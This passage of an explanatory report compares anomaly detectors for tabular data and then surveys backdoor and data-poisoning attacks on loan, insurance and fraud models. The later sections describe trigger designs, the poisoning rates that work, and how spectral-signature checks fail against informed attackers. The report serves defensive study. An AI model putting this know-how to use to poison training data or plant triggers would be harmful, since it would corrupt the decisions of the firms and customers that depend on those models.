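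A mixture of stored codes can still fall between two clusters. Gong and colleagues noticed that a complex combination of many codes might rebuild an anomaly well, so they set small weights to 0. This reduces the number of possible combinations, but half of one code plus half of another may be enough to fall between clusters.

The benefit of a memory also varies with the data. Cai and colleagues found that it raised AUROC from 67.5% to 69.6% on the chest X-rays but lowered it from 82.6% to 63.9% on a set of brain scans. A plain autoencoder with four units did better on the X-rays, at 72.9%, but the researchers identified that width from test results. *MedIAnomaly* (2024) points out that researchers still choose the width this way for existing methods, which a firm without labelled anomalies cannot do.

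### Making low errors scarce

Yoon and colleagues address the cause more directly. Their normalised autoencoder converts the reconstruction error E(x) into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Ω

Here Ω is the total of exp(−E(x)) over every possible record, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A low error in an empty region is now penalized, because it takes probability away from the reference data. The linear autoencoder could not be normalized this way, since its error is 0 along an endless line and Ω would be infinite.

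Nobody can calculate Ω exactly for a realistic network, so training relies on sampling. At each training step, the software generates records that the network rebuilds well, then raises the error on them and lowers it on the reference data. If sampling starts from reference records and takes only a few steps, it never reaches low-error regions far from those records, so the error there stays low. The method also changes each sample by small amounts, which works better for numeric fields such as income than for categorical fields such as occupation.

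The CMS Collaboration had trouble training this model. In one version, the errors grew without limit. A modified version was stable at first and detected the unusual jets, but later began to rebuild them, and this change did not show in the training loss. The researchers then trained the network to minimise the Wasserstein distance between the generated records and the reference data, which measures how far the generated records would have to move to match the reference data. This restored good detection and made it clear when to stop training, but training took up to ten times as long. Scoring was no slower than with an ordinary autoencoder.

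Yamaç and colleagues use artificial disturbances instead of sampling. They train the network to move its output towards the original record and away from the disturbed version. This change, a wider middle layer and several other changes together raised the AUROC on the digits from 86.6% to 92.9%. The mathematical guarantee holds only near the disturbances used in training, so a very different kind of anomaly may still have a low error.

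### Modelling variance and using neighbours

Squared error treats a miss of a given size as equally surprising everywhere. Tan, Yang and colleagues, in *MSS-PAE*, instead have the network predict both a value μ and a variance σ² for each feature. The score is

score = Σ [α(xⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ² + (1 − α) ln σⱼ²]

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. If the network is off by 0.2, the squared error is only 0.04. If it expected a variance of 0.01, however, the ratio in the first term is 4. In one artificial example, the predicted variance was low in the gap between two groups, so records there scored high.

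That behaviour isn't guaranteed, because the gap contains no reference records from which the network could learn the variance. In another of the researchers' examples, where the training data contained some outliers, the network predicted high variance in the space between the outliers and the normal records. A low α worked best in that case, whereas Tan and colleagues recommend a high α for clean data with several groups.

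As a correction, they also propose averaging a record with its nearest neighbours in the reference data and comparing this average, instead of the record itself, with the rebuilt version. The neighbours of (6, 6) are much closer to the centre, so the average is far from the rebuilt (6, 6) and the error is large.

On 32 tabular datasets, the mean AUROC was 78.7% for a plain autoencoder, 87.3% with variances and 89.6% with both changes. But for each dataset, the researchers used a labelled quarter of the data, which included known outliers, to tune the settings and choose the best of ten trained networks. A firm with no examples of the anomalies it is looking for would probably see a smaller gain.

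### When strange data look likely

An alternative to reconstruction is to model the probability density of the data and flag records with a low density, or likelihood. Normalising flows calculate this likelihood exactly by transforming the data step by step into a standard normal distribution. The approach can fail badly on images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites a flow trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. The flow usually assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to images like those in its training data, and its AUROC was 6.4%, far worse than guessing.

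Even a perfect model of normal records can miss anomalies. Suppose that normal records have independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, while the anomalies have the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.5. The anomalies are unusual because their features are all too close to average, but that is where the density of normal records is highest. Their mean log-likelihood is therefore higher than that of normal records by 0.375 per feature, or about 1.9 with five features and 1,125 with 3,000.

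In general, for a perfect model,

mean log-likelihood of normal records − mean log-likelihood of anomalies = KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q) − H(P)

where P is the distribution of normal records, Q is that of anomalies, and H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q ‖ P) is never negative, so the puzzle arises only when the normal records are enough more varied than the anomalies to outweigh it.

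Kim and colleagues looked for such failures in 47 tabular datasets, comparing a flow with 13 other detectors. They counted a dataset as a failure only if most of the other detectors beat the flow and all of those that beat it did so by more than a set margin. No dataset met this definition, even with a margin of 0.2 percentage points. The definition is lenient, since a dataset doesn't count if even one detector beats the flow by the margin or less. But the flow's AUROC was below 50% on only one dataset, where eight of the other detectors were also below 50%.

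Kim and colleagues give two reasons. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, while each photograph in the image example has 3,072 values, and the features in tables are less correlated. In four example tables, the number of independent directions in the data was 39% to 81% of the number of features, compared with at most 2% in four image datasets. They name genomics as an exception, and a credit file with hundreds of overlapping balance and payment features may be more like genomics data than like a typical benchmark table. The result also applies only to flows, not to reconstruction errors, which failed even on the CMS Collaboration's table of eight features.

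### Working without known anomalies

A firm that doesn't know what future anomalies will look like cannot judge its detector from normal records alone. The physicists' network got worse at detection as it got better at reconstruction, so a falling average error doesn't prove that detection is improving. Tests with known anomalies help, but only for the kinds they include, so a test on 8s would not have revealed the problem with 1s.

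Bouman and Heskes advise users to search for low-error regions. If the autoencoder's middle layer has two units, the firm can decode a grid of codes and look for records that have a low error but are far from the reference data. With more units, it would need an optimisation method that repeatedly adjusts a record, and an attacker with access to the detector could do the same. Staff then have to judge the results, since some of the records found may be legitimate. In a network trained on 0s and 1s, for example, one low-error region contained slanted 1s, which were uncommon but legitimate.

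Checks that don't depend on reconstruction are also worth keeping. A range check catches (6, 6), and the distance to the nearest reference record would flag the €100,000 loan. Averaging the errors of networks trained from different random seeds may remove low-error regions that appear in only some of them. Averaging would not help with (6, 6), because every fully trained linear autoencoder with one unit learns the same line.

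## How do autoencoders compare with other detectors on tabular data?

The anomalies an autoencoder misses matter most if another detector catches them. Several older and simpler methods catch (6, 6) and the €100,000 loan, but some of these methods cannot detect unusual combinations at all. The detectors' ranking also depends heavily on whether the reference data contain anomalies.

### How the other detectors score a record

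Isolation forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008, measures how easily random cuts separate a record from the rest. To build a tree, the software samples some reference records, picks a feature at random and splits the sample at a random value of that feature. It then splits each part in the same way until every record is alone. A record in a sparse area usually needs few splits. The score averages over many trees:

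score = 2^(−h / c)

Here h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the record, and c is the average expected for a sample of that size. Scores near 1 indicate anomalies, and scores well below 0.5 indicate normal records.

Each split uses only one feature, but a series of splits can isolate a combination. If a tree splits income at 1.5 and then the credit limit at 0, (2, −2) ends up alone, while (2, 2) is still among other people with high incomes and high limits. But when there are many features, few trees split on both income and limit. If a record passes through eight splits and each uses one of 50 features at random, the chance that both are used is about 2%, compared with 99% if they are the only two features.

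Nearest-neighbour detectors score a record by its distance to the k closest reference records. The distance uses all the features together, so an unusual combination raises it. Among 10,000 reference records that follow the income and limit example, the closest to (2, 2) is typically a few hundredths of a unit away, and the closest to (2, −2) is about 1.8 units away. However, the firm has to keep the reference data and search them for every incoming record.

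Local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of records around the incoming record with the density around its neighbours. This helps when some groups are more spread out than others. For example, small personal loans may lie much closer together than mortgages, so a gap that is normal between two mortgages can be suspicious among personal loans. LOF can detect unusual combinations for the same reason that nearest neighbours can.

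Tail methods treat every feature separately. *ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) estimates how far into the tail of its own feature's distribution each value lies, then combines these tail probabilities into one score. In the running example, about 2.3% of incomes are above 2 and about 2.3% of limits are below −2. Adding up −ln p gives both (2, 2) and (2, −2) a score of 7.6. Shuffling each column of the reference data independently would destroy every relationship among the features without changing any score. COPOD is named after the copula, a function that describes how features depend on each other, but *ADBench* lists it with ECOD among the detectors that treat each feature independently.

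Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map the reference records close to a fixed point and scores a new record by how far from that point the network maps it. The network combines the features, so it can learn which combinations are normal. It could also meet the training objective by mapping every record to the same point, so Deep SVDD restricts the network to prevent this.

The newest rivals build on TabPFN, a network that its developers trained once on artificial tables. Given a new table, it uses the rows as examples and makes predictions without further training. Marszałek, Kuśmierczyk and Śmieja (2026), in *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown*, describe TabPFN's own extension for anomaly detection, which predicts the features one after another and multiplies the probabilities:

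p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

An income of 2 is fairly likely, but a limit of −2 is extremely unlikely given that income, so the product is tiny and the record looks anomalous.

Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, detect anomalies using TabPFN's embeddings, which are the network's internal descriptions of records. Their ZEN method measures the distance from each record's embedding to the nearest reference embeddings, repeats this with several random halves of the features, and combines the results. Their FOCUS method first retrains part of the network for two epochs to move the reference embeddings closer to a fixed centre, much as in Deep SVDD. Each embedding depends on several features at once, so both methods can detect unusual combinations.

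### Which detectors find unusual combinations?

*ADBench* (2022) provides the most direct test. It compared 14 unsupervised detectors, which learn without labelled anomalies, on artificial anomalies that break the usual relationships among the features (dependency anomalies). Nearest neighbours ranked first and LOF second. Across all 57 of the benchmark's datasets, no unsupervised detector was statistically better than the rest. None of the 14 was a plain autoencoder, but they included Deep SVDD and Zong and colleagues' combination of an autoencoder with a mixture model, which both did worse than simpler methods.

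Results for individual datasets fit this pattern. The table shows AUROC for three of the datasets that Bershtman and Cohen used, with anomalies left in the reference data.

| Detector | Vowels | Letter | Mammography |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearest neighbours | 97.0% | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| FOCUS | 96.0% | 87.4% | 84.8% |
| LOF | 93.4% | 85.4% | 76.3% |
| Isolation forest | 70.0% | 63.4% | 85.8% |
| Deep SVDD | 53.2% | 50.3% | 81.6% |
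| PCA | 51.2% | 51.2% | 89.9% |
| ECOD | 51.0% | 56.3% | 90.4% |
| COPOD | 42.6% | 55.5% | 90.3% |

On the first two datasets, speech sounds and images of letters, the neighbour methods did well and the tail methods did little better than guessing, or worse, so the anomalies there are probably unusual combinations of feature values. Isolation forest scored between the two, as expected of a method that tests few pairs of features. The tail methods came first on the mammography data, where many anomalies evidently have an extreme value in at least one feature.

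A detector's average score over many datasets hides this difference. ECOD and COPOD on their own are of little use to a firm that wants to catch unusual combinations, even where their averages are respectable. PCA's failure on vowels and letters suggests that autoencoders could fail too, since a linear autoencoder keeps the same directions as PCA. A nonlinear one might do better, but Bershtman and Cohen did not test one.

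### Clean and contaminated reference data

In a comparison published in October 2026, Bershtman and Cohen ran each detector twice on 47 datasets from ADBench. In the clean test, the reference data were usually 70% of the normal records. In the contaminated test, they were a random 70% of all records, with anomalies left in at their natural rate of 0.03% to 39.9%, depending on the dataset. The table gives the mean AUROC for the main detectors.

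| Detector | Clean | Contaminated | Drop in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FOCUS | 85.9% | 80.0% | 5.9 |
| ZEN | 85.2% | 79.7% | 5.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.1% | 73.9% | 11.2 |
| LOF | 82.9% | 65.4% | 17.5 |
| Isolation forest | 79.6% | 76.4% | 3.2 |
| PCA | 76.7% | 72.5% | 4.2 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.7% | 70.9% | 3.8 |
| COPOD | 74.5% | 74.4% | 0.1 |
| ECOD | 74.2% | 73.9% | 0.3 |

With clean data, the old nearest-neighbour method came within a point of FOCUS and had a better average rank, but it fell behind isolation forest when the data was contaminated. FOCUS led isolation forest by 3.6 points on average but won on only 28 of the 47 datasets.

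Contamination hurts neighbour methods because an anomaly in the reference data makes similar anomalies seem normal. Suppose the detector averages the distances to the five nearest reference records. If the reference data contain one application at (2, −2), one of the five distances for a new application at the same point is 0, and its score falls by about a fifth. If the reference data contain five applications there, the new one scores 0, lower than almost any honest applicant. Fraudsters who reuse a method that worked would produce such repeated applications.

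It also appears in http, a web traffic dataset. About 27 anomalies remained in its reference data, and nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 1.6%, compared with 100.0% for isolation forest. Nearest neighbours ranked nearly every anomaly as more normal than the normal records, presumably because the anomalies closely resemble each other. This dataset accounts for at most about 2 of the 11 points that nearest neighbours lost on average.

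The tail methods hardly changed, since a few anomalies barely shift the distribution of a single feature. But the comparison slightly overstates their robustness. The standard software for ECOD and COPOD calculates some of its statistics from the batch of records it is scoring, so some anomalies influence the scores even in the clean test. Isolation forest is protected differently, because each tree uses only a small sample of the reference data, which rarely contains enough similar anomalies to form a dense group.

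ZEN and FOCUS reduce the damage by giving less weight to suspicious reference records. They first estimate how isolated each reference record is from the others, then calculate a trust weight

w = exp(−λa)

where a is the isolation estimate and λ sets the strength of the correction. They divide every distance to that record by w. Anomalies in the reference data had an average weight of 0.70, which increases distances to them by about 43%, while normal records averaged 1.16. A new record next to an old anomaly therefore no longer appears to have such a close neighbour.

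This step raised ZEN's mean AUROC by 2.8 points, more than any other part of the method. Its benefit grew with contamination, from 0.1 points when 2% of the reference records were inserted anomalies to 2.0 points when 20% were. However, the benefit depends on the anomalies being isolated. The estimate uses the 50 nearest neighbours, so a group of more than 50 near-identical anomalies would probably keep its full weight. In *ADBench*, which copied anomalies to simulate repeated errors, the median AUROC of unsupervised detectors fell by 16% when each anomaly appeared six times.

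FOCUS is also slow, scoring about 3,500 records a minute on an A100, a high-end data-centre chip. That rate may be enough for loan applications, but a large card network handles far more payments a minute. Bershtman and Cohen tested FOCUS with at most 10,000 records per dataset.

### Where does a plain autoencoder rank?

*How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did include a plain autoencoder in its comparison on the same 47 datasets. With clean reference data, the autoencoder's mean AUROC was 82.9%, compared with 79.8% for isolation forest and 74.8% for Deep SVDD. The isolation forest and Deep SVDD results are within 0.2 points of Bershtman and Cohen's, which suggests that an autoencoder would also have scored in the low 80s in their clean test. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies differ by four points on another detector.

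An untrained network had the best mean in the study, 86.4%. It passes each record through a single layer of 512 units with random weights, then calculates the Mahalanobis distance of the result from the reference data. A linear, invertible layer would leave that distance unchanged, so the improvement has to come from the nonlinear function, which shrinks negative values to a hundredth of their size. If some anomalies have the same average as normal records before this step but vary more, their average is higher afterwards, because the large positive values remain and the large negative ones nearly vanish. The Mahalanobis distance can then reflect this difference.

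Yi and colleagues chose the network's settings on three of the 47 datasets and ran most competitors with default settings, which gives the untrained network a small advantage. Several detectors based on neighbours or on noise were statistically level with it, but the autoencoder was not. A firm should therefore check whether its trained autoencoder beats this baseline, which takes seconds to build, because the training has added little if it does not.

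There is less evidence on autoencoders with contaminated reference data. Wei and Armanfard (2026), in *ICLAD*, tested one on 57 datasets with both clean and contaminated reference data. It scored below their own detector, which had the highest mean AUROC in both settings, at about 84.0% with clean data and 75.2% with contaminated data. The contaminated test was severe because roughly 63% of the test records were also in the reference data, which they drew at random with replacement from the test set. Sattarov and colleagues' results on card defaults also indicate that contamination hurts a plain autoencoder.

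*Revisiting Energy-Based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Niimi, August 2026) reports results more favourable to autoencoders. The first dataset covers 45,211 customers whom a Portuguese bank contacted to sell term deposits. Niimi trained the detectors on customers who did not subscribe and treated the 11.7% who did as anomalies. The second dataset, NSL-KDD, contains network traffic, and the anomalies are denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with requests. Each figure is a mean AUROC over 20 runs.

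| Detector | Bank Marketing | NSL-KDD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Autoencoder | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| LOF | 65.9% | 76.7% |
| Deep SVDD | 65.0% | 94.0% |
| ECOD | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| COPOD | 63.7% | 96.3% |
| Isolation forest | 61.7% | 96.4% |

The autoencoder beat these detectors on both datasets, but the set-up favoured it. It learned from all the training records, while isolation forest, LOF, ECOD and COPOD learned from a random 8,000. Niimi also scored the full dataset, including the normal records that the autoencoder had learned to rebuild. The preprocessing sorted most numbers into about five ranges and turned each range into a yes-or-no column. This removed much of the information about how far out a value lies, which isolation forest, ECOD and COPOD rely on.

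The preparation probably made a large difference. ADBench contains a slightly different version of the same bank's data under the name "campaign". With clean reference data, Bershtman and Cohen obtained an AUROC of 73.5% for isolation forest on it, almost 12 points more than in Niimi's test. HBOS, a simple method that builds a separate histogram for each feature, reached 80.0%. The two versions have different features, which may explain part of the gap, but the autoencoder can't be relied on to lead by 11 points on other bank data.

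Niimi's more useful result may be about combining detectors. A deep Boltzmann machine, an older type of network that assigns a single "energy" to the whole record, had an AUROC of 71.3% on the bank data. Averaging its ranking with the autoencoder's raised the AUROC to 74.5%. Combining the autoencoder with any of the other detectors did not help and sometimes made it worse. A second detector is therefore worth adding only if it catches different anomalies and isn't much weaker overall.

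### Detectors that learn from artificial anomalies

Some researchers train a network similar to TabPFN specifically to find anomalies, instead of adapting TabPFN itself. They generate millions of artificial tables, insert known anomalies and train the network to identify them. Given a firm's reference data as examples, the trained network estimates the probability that a new record is an anomaly. This is called in-context detection, because the network adapts to the examples without changing its weights.

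The artificial tables used to train such a network determine what it can handle. Wei and Armanfard trained one version of ICLAD only with clean reference data and another with contaminated and partly labelled data as well. Both scored 84.0% when the reference data were clean, but when the data were contaminated, the broader training raised the score from 68.3% to 75.2%. The gain was weaker where a firm would set its threshold, however. On measures that depend on precision, ICLAD did worse than strong older methods when the reference data were contaminated.

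The type of artificial anomaly matters too. ICLAD's training data includes normal records with some categories swapped for other valid ones, which is one way to create an unusual combination. The artificial anomalies for TACTIC, the detector by Marszałek and colleagues, include points far from the data, points on the edge of a group, whole separate groups and classes from other artificial tables, but not ADBench's dependency anomalies. TACTIC had the best average rank on 38 datasets in both the clean and the contaminated test, but that does not show how well it finds unusual combinations.

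Marszałek and colleagues found that the performance of TabPFN's own extension dropped quickly as they added anomalies to the reference data, which they attribute to the network being trained for classification rather than anomaly detection. In Bershtman and Cohen's test with contaminated data, the extension averaged only 68.3% on the 44 datasets where they ran it. A pretrained network is therefore not automatically better than isolation forest, which needs far less compute.

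A language model can also write a detector. In *LLM as Detector*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a model a summary of the normal data, including estimated cause-and-effect links between features, and the model returns a program that scores records. They report better results than 15 other methods on 24 datasets. One part of the program penalises an abnormal value whose causes look normal. It would probably miss (2, −2), because the income and the limit are equally far from their averages, but another part, which uses the Mahalanobis distance, would catch it. Staff can read such a program and check for gaps like this, which they cannot do with a network's weights.

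### What the benchmarks count as an anomaly

Most of these results come from datasets built for another purpose. Researchers usually turn a classification dataset into an anomaly benchmark by labelling one or more classes as anomalies. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which reuses ADBench's tables, describes converting datasets with several classes by setting one class against the rest. In Niimi's bank data, the "anomalies" are people who bought a savings product, whose records need not be unusual.

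In two of Bershtman and Cohen's datasets, vertebral and yeast, all 19 detectors they tried scored below 50% in the contaminated test. The records labelled as anomalies were, on the whole, more typical than the others, so a detector that was better at finding statistically unusual records could score even lower. Anomalies are also common in some of the datasets. They make up 39.9% of a dataset of spam emails and about 35% of two medical ones, far more than the share of manipulated records that a lender would expect. Only two of the 47 datasets, on bank marketing and card fraud, concern finance.

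The anomalies in ADBench's "backdoor" dataset are attacks on computer systems, where a backdoor is a hidden way into a machine, not the result of tampering with a scoring model. Wei and Armanfard list the dataset under network data. It contains 95,329 records, 2.4% of them anomalies, and FOCUS scored 98.2% on it with clean reference data. A high score on this dataset is no evidence that a detector would find the trigger for a tampered model.

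The original software also has a fault. It enlarges every dataset of fewer than 1,000 records to 1,000 by drawing records with repetition before it separates the reference data from the test data. Bershtman and Cohen found that this affects 12 of the 47 datasets. In those 12, an average of 88.5% of the test records in the contaminated setting had an exact copy in the reference data, as did 91.5% of the normal test records in the clean setting. A normal record with a copy has a neighbour at distance 0, so neighbour methods appear better than they are. Bershtman and Cohen corrected the fault, but Marszałek and colleagues followed the original procedure, and their 38 datasets include all 12 affected ones. Their mean AUROC of 90.4% for TACTIC with clean data is therefore probably too high and is not comparable with the 85.9% for FOCUS.

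If a firm has even a few confirmed anomalies, training on them can matter more than which unsupervised detector it chooses. In *ADBench*, most methods designed for a small number of labels beat the best unsupervised detector once 1% of the anomalies were labelled. Yao and colleagues found that the advantage of such methods over ordinary classifiers soon disappears as more anomalies are labelled. With 1% labelled, the best specialised method had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.555, compared with 0.521 for CatBoost, a standard classifier built from decision trees. With 10% labelled, CatBoost led by 0.715 to 0.691. Labels of past errors and frauds help a firm find similar cases, but it is unlikely to have examples of a trigger that an attacker has kept secret.

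## How do planted triggers work, and can the model or its training data reveal them?

A backdoored model has learned the ordinary relationship between the features and the outcome, along with an exception for records that carry the trigger. An attacker needs access to the model or its training data to plant the exception. The firm's chance of finding it depends on which of the two the attacker used and which the firm can inspect.

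### Who could plant a backdoor?

Pleiter and colleagues consider two ways an attacker could plant a backdoor. In the first, the firm outsources training to a dishonest third party, which controls everything about the model. In the second, the firm trains its own model, but the attacker supplies some of the data and plants the backdoor by poisoning, which means adding altered records to the training data. In a loan dataset, these might be records that carry the trigger and are labelled "repaid", whether or not the borrower repaid.

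Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, describe how a dishonest broker or a single local branch could poison an insurer's model by submitting altered records as ordinary business. The motive might be sales bonuses, since a model that underestimates claims leads to lower premiums, which are easier to sell. The attacker can wait until the insurer retrains the model on new data. But Kühlem and colleagues think that getting the records into the training set is probably harder than designing them. They consider attacks fairly easy for insiders, and the risk from outsiders relatively low in the cases they studied. An outside provider that trains the model, like the dishonest one in the bank example from Goldwasser and colleagues, does not face the difficulty of getting records into the training set.

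TabPFN takes its examples from a table at prediction time, so an attacker only has to alter that table. The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of records carrying the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen output. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), 10 poisoned rows among 2,000 rows of network traffic gave a mean success rate of 95.9% on TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% on TabICL, a similar model. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a rate of 0%, but it was trained on clean data and never used the altered table, so this result is not evidence that it resists poisoning.

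### Why accuracy tests miss it

If one ordinary application in 100,000 happens to contain the trigger, a test on 10,000 held-out applications has a 90% chance of including none. If one does appear, a wrong prediction on it lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, which normal variation between training runs would easily hide.

Comparing a retrained model with its predecessor does not reveal a planted trigger either. When Kühlem and colleagues added 1,000 poisoned records to the 12,335 they used to train fraud models, precision and recall on ordinary claims stayed the same.

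### What does a trigger look like?

An out-of-range trigger uses a value that the feature never takes in clean data, such as a loan term longer than any the lender offers. A model learns the trigger easily because the value appears only in records with the label the attacker chose. A range check on incoming records would stop it, and many categorical fields cannot hold such a value.

An in-range trigger uses only ordinary values. Pleiter and colleagues combined the most common values of three features and confirmed that no clean record contained all three. Their trigger is an unusual combination, like the high income with the tiny credit limit. The model has to learn that the three values matter only together, which takes more poisoned records.

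Both of these triggers overwrite features with fixed values. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection, distinguishes such replacement triggers from addition triggers, which adjust the values already in a record. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) presents an addition trigger that works on both categories and numbers and keeps every value within its normal range. The final values depend on the original record, so two applications carrying the trigger need not share any value, and a firm cannot block it with a list of forbidden combinations.

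Poisoned records usually have false labels, which an auditor might find by checking whether the borrower repaid. Pleiter and colleagues also tested a "clean-label" attack, in which every label is true because the attacker alters only records that already have the desired outcome. This attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests but required more altered records. On a dataset of forest types, one network learned an out-of-range trigger from 37 falsely labelled records among roughly 370,000, but needed 121 when the labels were true.

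### How often did the triggers work?

Pleiter and colleagues tested in-range triggers on four public datasets, covering loans, forest types, particle collisions and objects in the sky. They mainly attacked three transformers, which are neural networks that learn how features relate to each other. In most cases, the attack success rate reached about 100% with no more than 3% of the records poisoned. The main exception was a network called SAINT, which averaged 90% on the sky data. XGBoost was also vulnerable, usually at very low poisoning rates.

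For the loan data, 3% would be almost 18,000 of the 589,000 records. An outside trainer can easily add that many, but a single broker probably cannot.

A high success rate does not always mean that the backdoor caused the predictions. On the particle data, the in-range trigger led even a clean model to predict the attacker's chosen class most of the time. If a loan model behaved this way, an applicant who falsely stated those three values would usually get approval without any backdoor. A fair test compares the backdoored model's output with a clean model's output on the same altered records. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) makes this comparison for boosted trees, the type of model that XGBoost builds. The success rate was low for a model trained on clean data and rose to 100% when the researchers added poisoned records to the finished model.

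### Why did the attack fail on car insurance?

Kühlem and colleagues attacked two kinds of insurance model, with very different results. The first kind, trained on 11,123 records, predicts how much a health insurance customer will claim. Adding one record with a falsely low claim was enough to halve the model's later prediction for the same record. The researchers then added up to 30 records that shared a pattern, such as a particular disease, city and job, but otherwise differed. A few such records were enough to lower the predictions for new records with the pattern. This worked for all three patterns they tried, on both a neural network and a boosted-tree model.

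The second kind classifies car insurance claims as fraudulent or honest. Even with identical copies of one record, the researchers usually had to add at least 200 before the model passed that record as honest. When they kept the pattern fixed and varied the rest of each copy, the boosted trees learned none of the three patterns, even from 1,000 added records. The neural network responded unreliably to one pattern.

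The researchers attribute the difference partly to the data. In the health data, some features that strongly affect the prediction have rare values, and a few poisoned records can dominate what a model learns about one. The most successful pattern on the car data also used a rare value, a misspelt car make that occurred only three times in the training set. The car data also have more than twice as many features, so a pattern may have to include more of them to change the result.

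Model size probably matters as well. The health network had 52,291 adjustable parameters and the car network had 701. Making the car-fraud trees much more complex made them far easier to attack. But shrinking the health network did not protect it, and shrinking the health trees helped only a little.

Finally, the researchers had tuned the car-claim models to miss as little fraud as possible. The boosted trees caught 88 of 92 fraudulent claims in the test data but also flagged 639 of 1,450 honest ones. The trees' settings gave each fraudulent training record about 60 times the weight of an honest one, so a poisoned record labeled "honest" would have had little influence.

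Because of these differences, a firm cannot estimate its own risk from published success rates. It can instead poison a copy of its training data, retrain the model and measure the effect. Kühlem and colleagues recommend evaluating attacks this way for critical uses.

The patterns also limited who could benefit, because an applicant cannot change their age or city without making a false statement that might void the contract. A firm can reduce the risk further by dropping features that applicants can easily manipulate and that add little accuracy.

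### A test on a commercial platform

Tajalli and colleagues compared their record-dependent trigger with the in-range trigger of Pleiter and colleagues, poisoning 2% of the records. They used XGBoost and three transformers, and also uploaded poisoned data to Vertex AI, Google's commercial platform that automatically prepares data and trains a model. The table gives attack success rates, and its first two results columns show the range across the four models.

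| Dataset | In-range trigger | Record-dependent trigger | Record-dependent trigger on Vertex AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal incomes | 2–19% | 93–100% | 98% |
| Bank marketing | 24–99% | 88–100% | 97% |
| Forest types | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Card fraud | 97–100% | 95–100% | 100% |
| Particle collisions | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |

The in-range trigger almost completely failed on the income data. This is probably because most people in this dataset have no capital gains or losses, so a combination of the most common values may be fairly ordinary. If many clean records contain the trigger with its normal outcome, they counteract the poisoned ones. An in-range trigger therefore works best when it is rare, but rarity also makes it visible to an anomaly detector.

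Vertex AI gave no warning about the data or the model. Accuracy on clean records fell from 87.3% to 87.2% for the income data and rose slightly for the bank marketing data. Google does not publish the details of its safeguards, so the test cannot show which ones the poisoned records passed.

In the Vertex AI test on card fraud, the attacker's chosen output was "fraud", so the trigger made genuine payments look fraudulent. A criminal would normally want the reverse. Tajalli and colleagues tested the reverse on their own models and report success rates of at least 99.8%. But about 99.8% of the payments in this dataset are genuine, and a clean model would label nearly all of them as genuine anyway. Unless the test used only fraudulent payments, that figure is weak evidence of a working backdoor.

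The researchers also assumed that the attacker could see the whole training set. When they let the attacker see only 10% of it, the attack's success rate fell to between 52% and 83% on the bank marketing data, the smallest of the five datasets, but stayed above 99% on the three largest.

### Looking for poisoned records in the training data

Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, looks for poisoned records by their effect inside a neural network. The firm runs every training record through the finished model and saves the activations, the numbers that one of the last layers produces. If the network has learned to respond to the trigger, poisoned records should have similar activations that differ from the rest. The method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and scores each record by how far it lies along that direction:

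score(x) = [(h(x) − h̄) · v]²

Here h(x) is the list of activations for record x, h̄ is the average of these lists across records, and v is the direction of greatest variation. The firm removes the records with the highest scores and retrains the model.

The method works only if the poisoned records affect the direction v. Suppose that a share ε of the records is poisoned and that their activations are shifted by a distance d. If the variance along the line of the shift would otherwise be s², it becomes

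s² + ε(1 − ε)d²

Suppose ε is 2%, s² is 1, and the largest variance in any other direction is 2. A shift of 10 raises the variance along the shift to about 3, so v points towards the poisoned records. A shift of 3 raises it only to about 1.2, so v instead reflects some natural difference, perhaps between small loans and mortgages, and the method removes unusual honest customers.

Pleiter and colleagues applied spectral signatures to one of their transformers. Poisoned and clean records separated clearly in most cases, but the in-range trigger was harder to see on the forest data, and the two groups overlapped on the particle data. The check mostly failed when the researchers assumed an attacker who knew about it.

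Tajalli and colleagues made the defender's task easier by revealing the true poisoning rate, then removed 1.5 times that share of records. The method still failed in more than 75% of cases, and it often discarded clean records from every class. It did best on the bank marketing data. Beatrix, a check that compares correlations among activations, detected none of the backdoors. Two general outlier detectors run on the poisoned data also failed.

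The larger problem is that the spectral signatures method requires the poisoned records, which a dishonest outside trainer will not hand over. It also requires a neural network's activations, so a firm cannot apply it directly to XGBoost.

Removing the effect of poisoned records is easier once a firm knows which ones they are. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* describes a way to delete chosen records from a trained boosted-tree model without retraining it from scratch. Deleting the poisoned records returned the attack success rate to the level of a clean model, but the researchers had added those records themselves and knew which to delete.

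### Pruning and retraining

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. The firm runs clean records through the network and deletes the neurons that respond least, because some of them may serve only the backdoor. It then trains the remaining network briefly on clean records to restore accuracy. The firm needs the model's weights and trustworthy records, but not the original training data, so it can use this method even if it outsourced the training.

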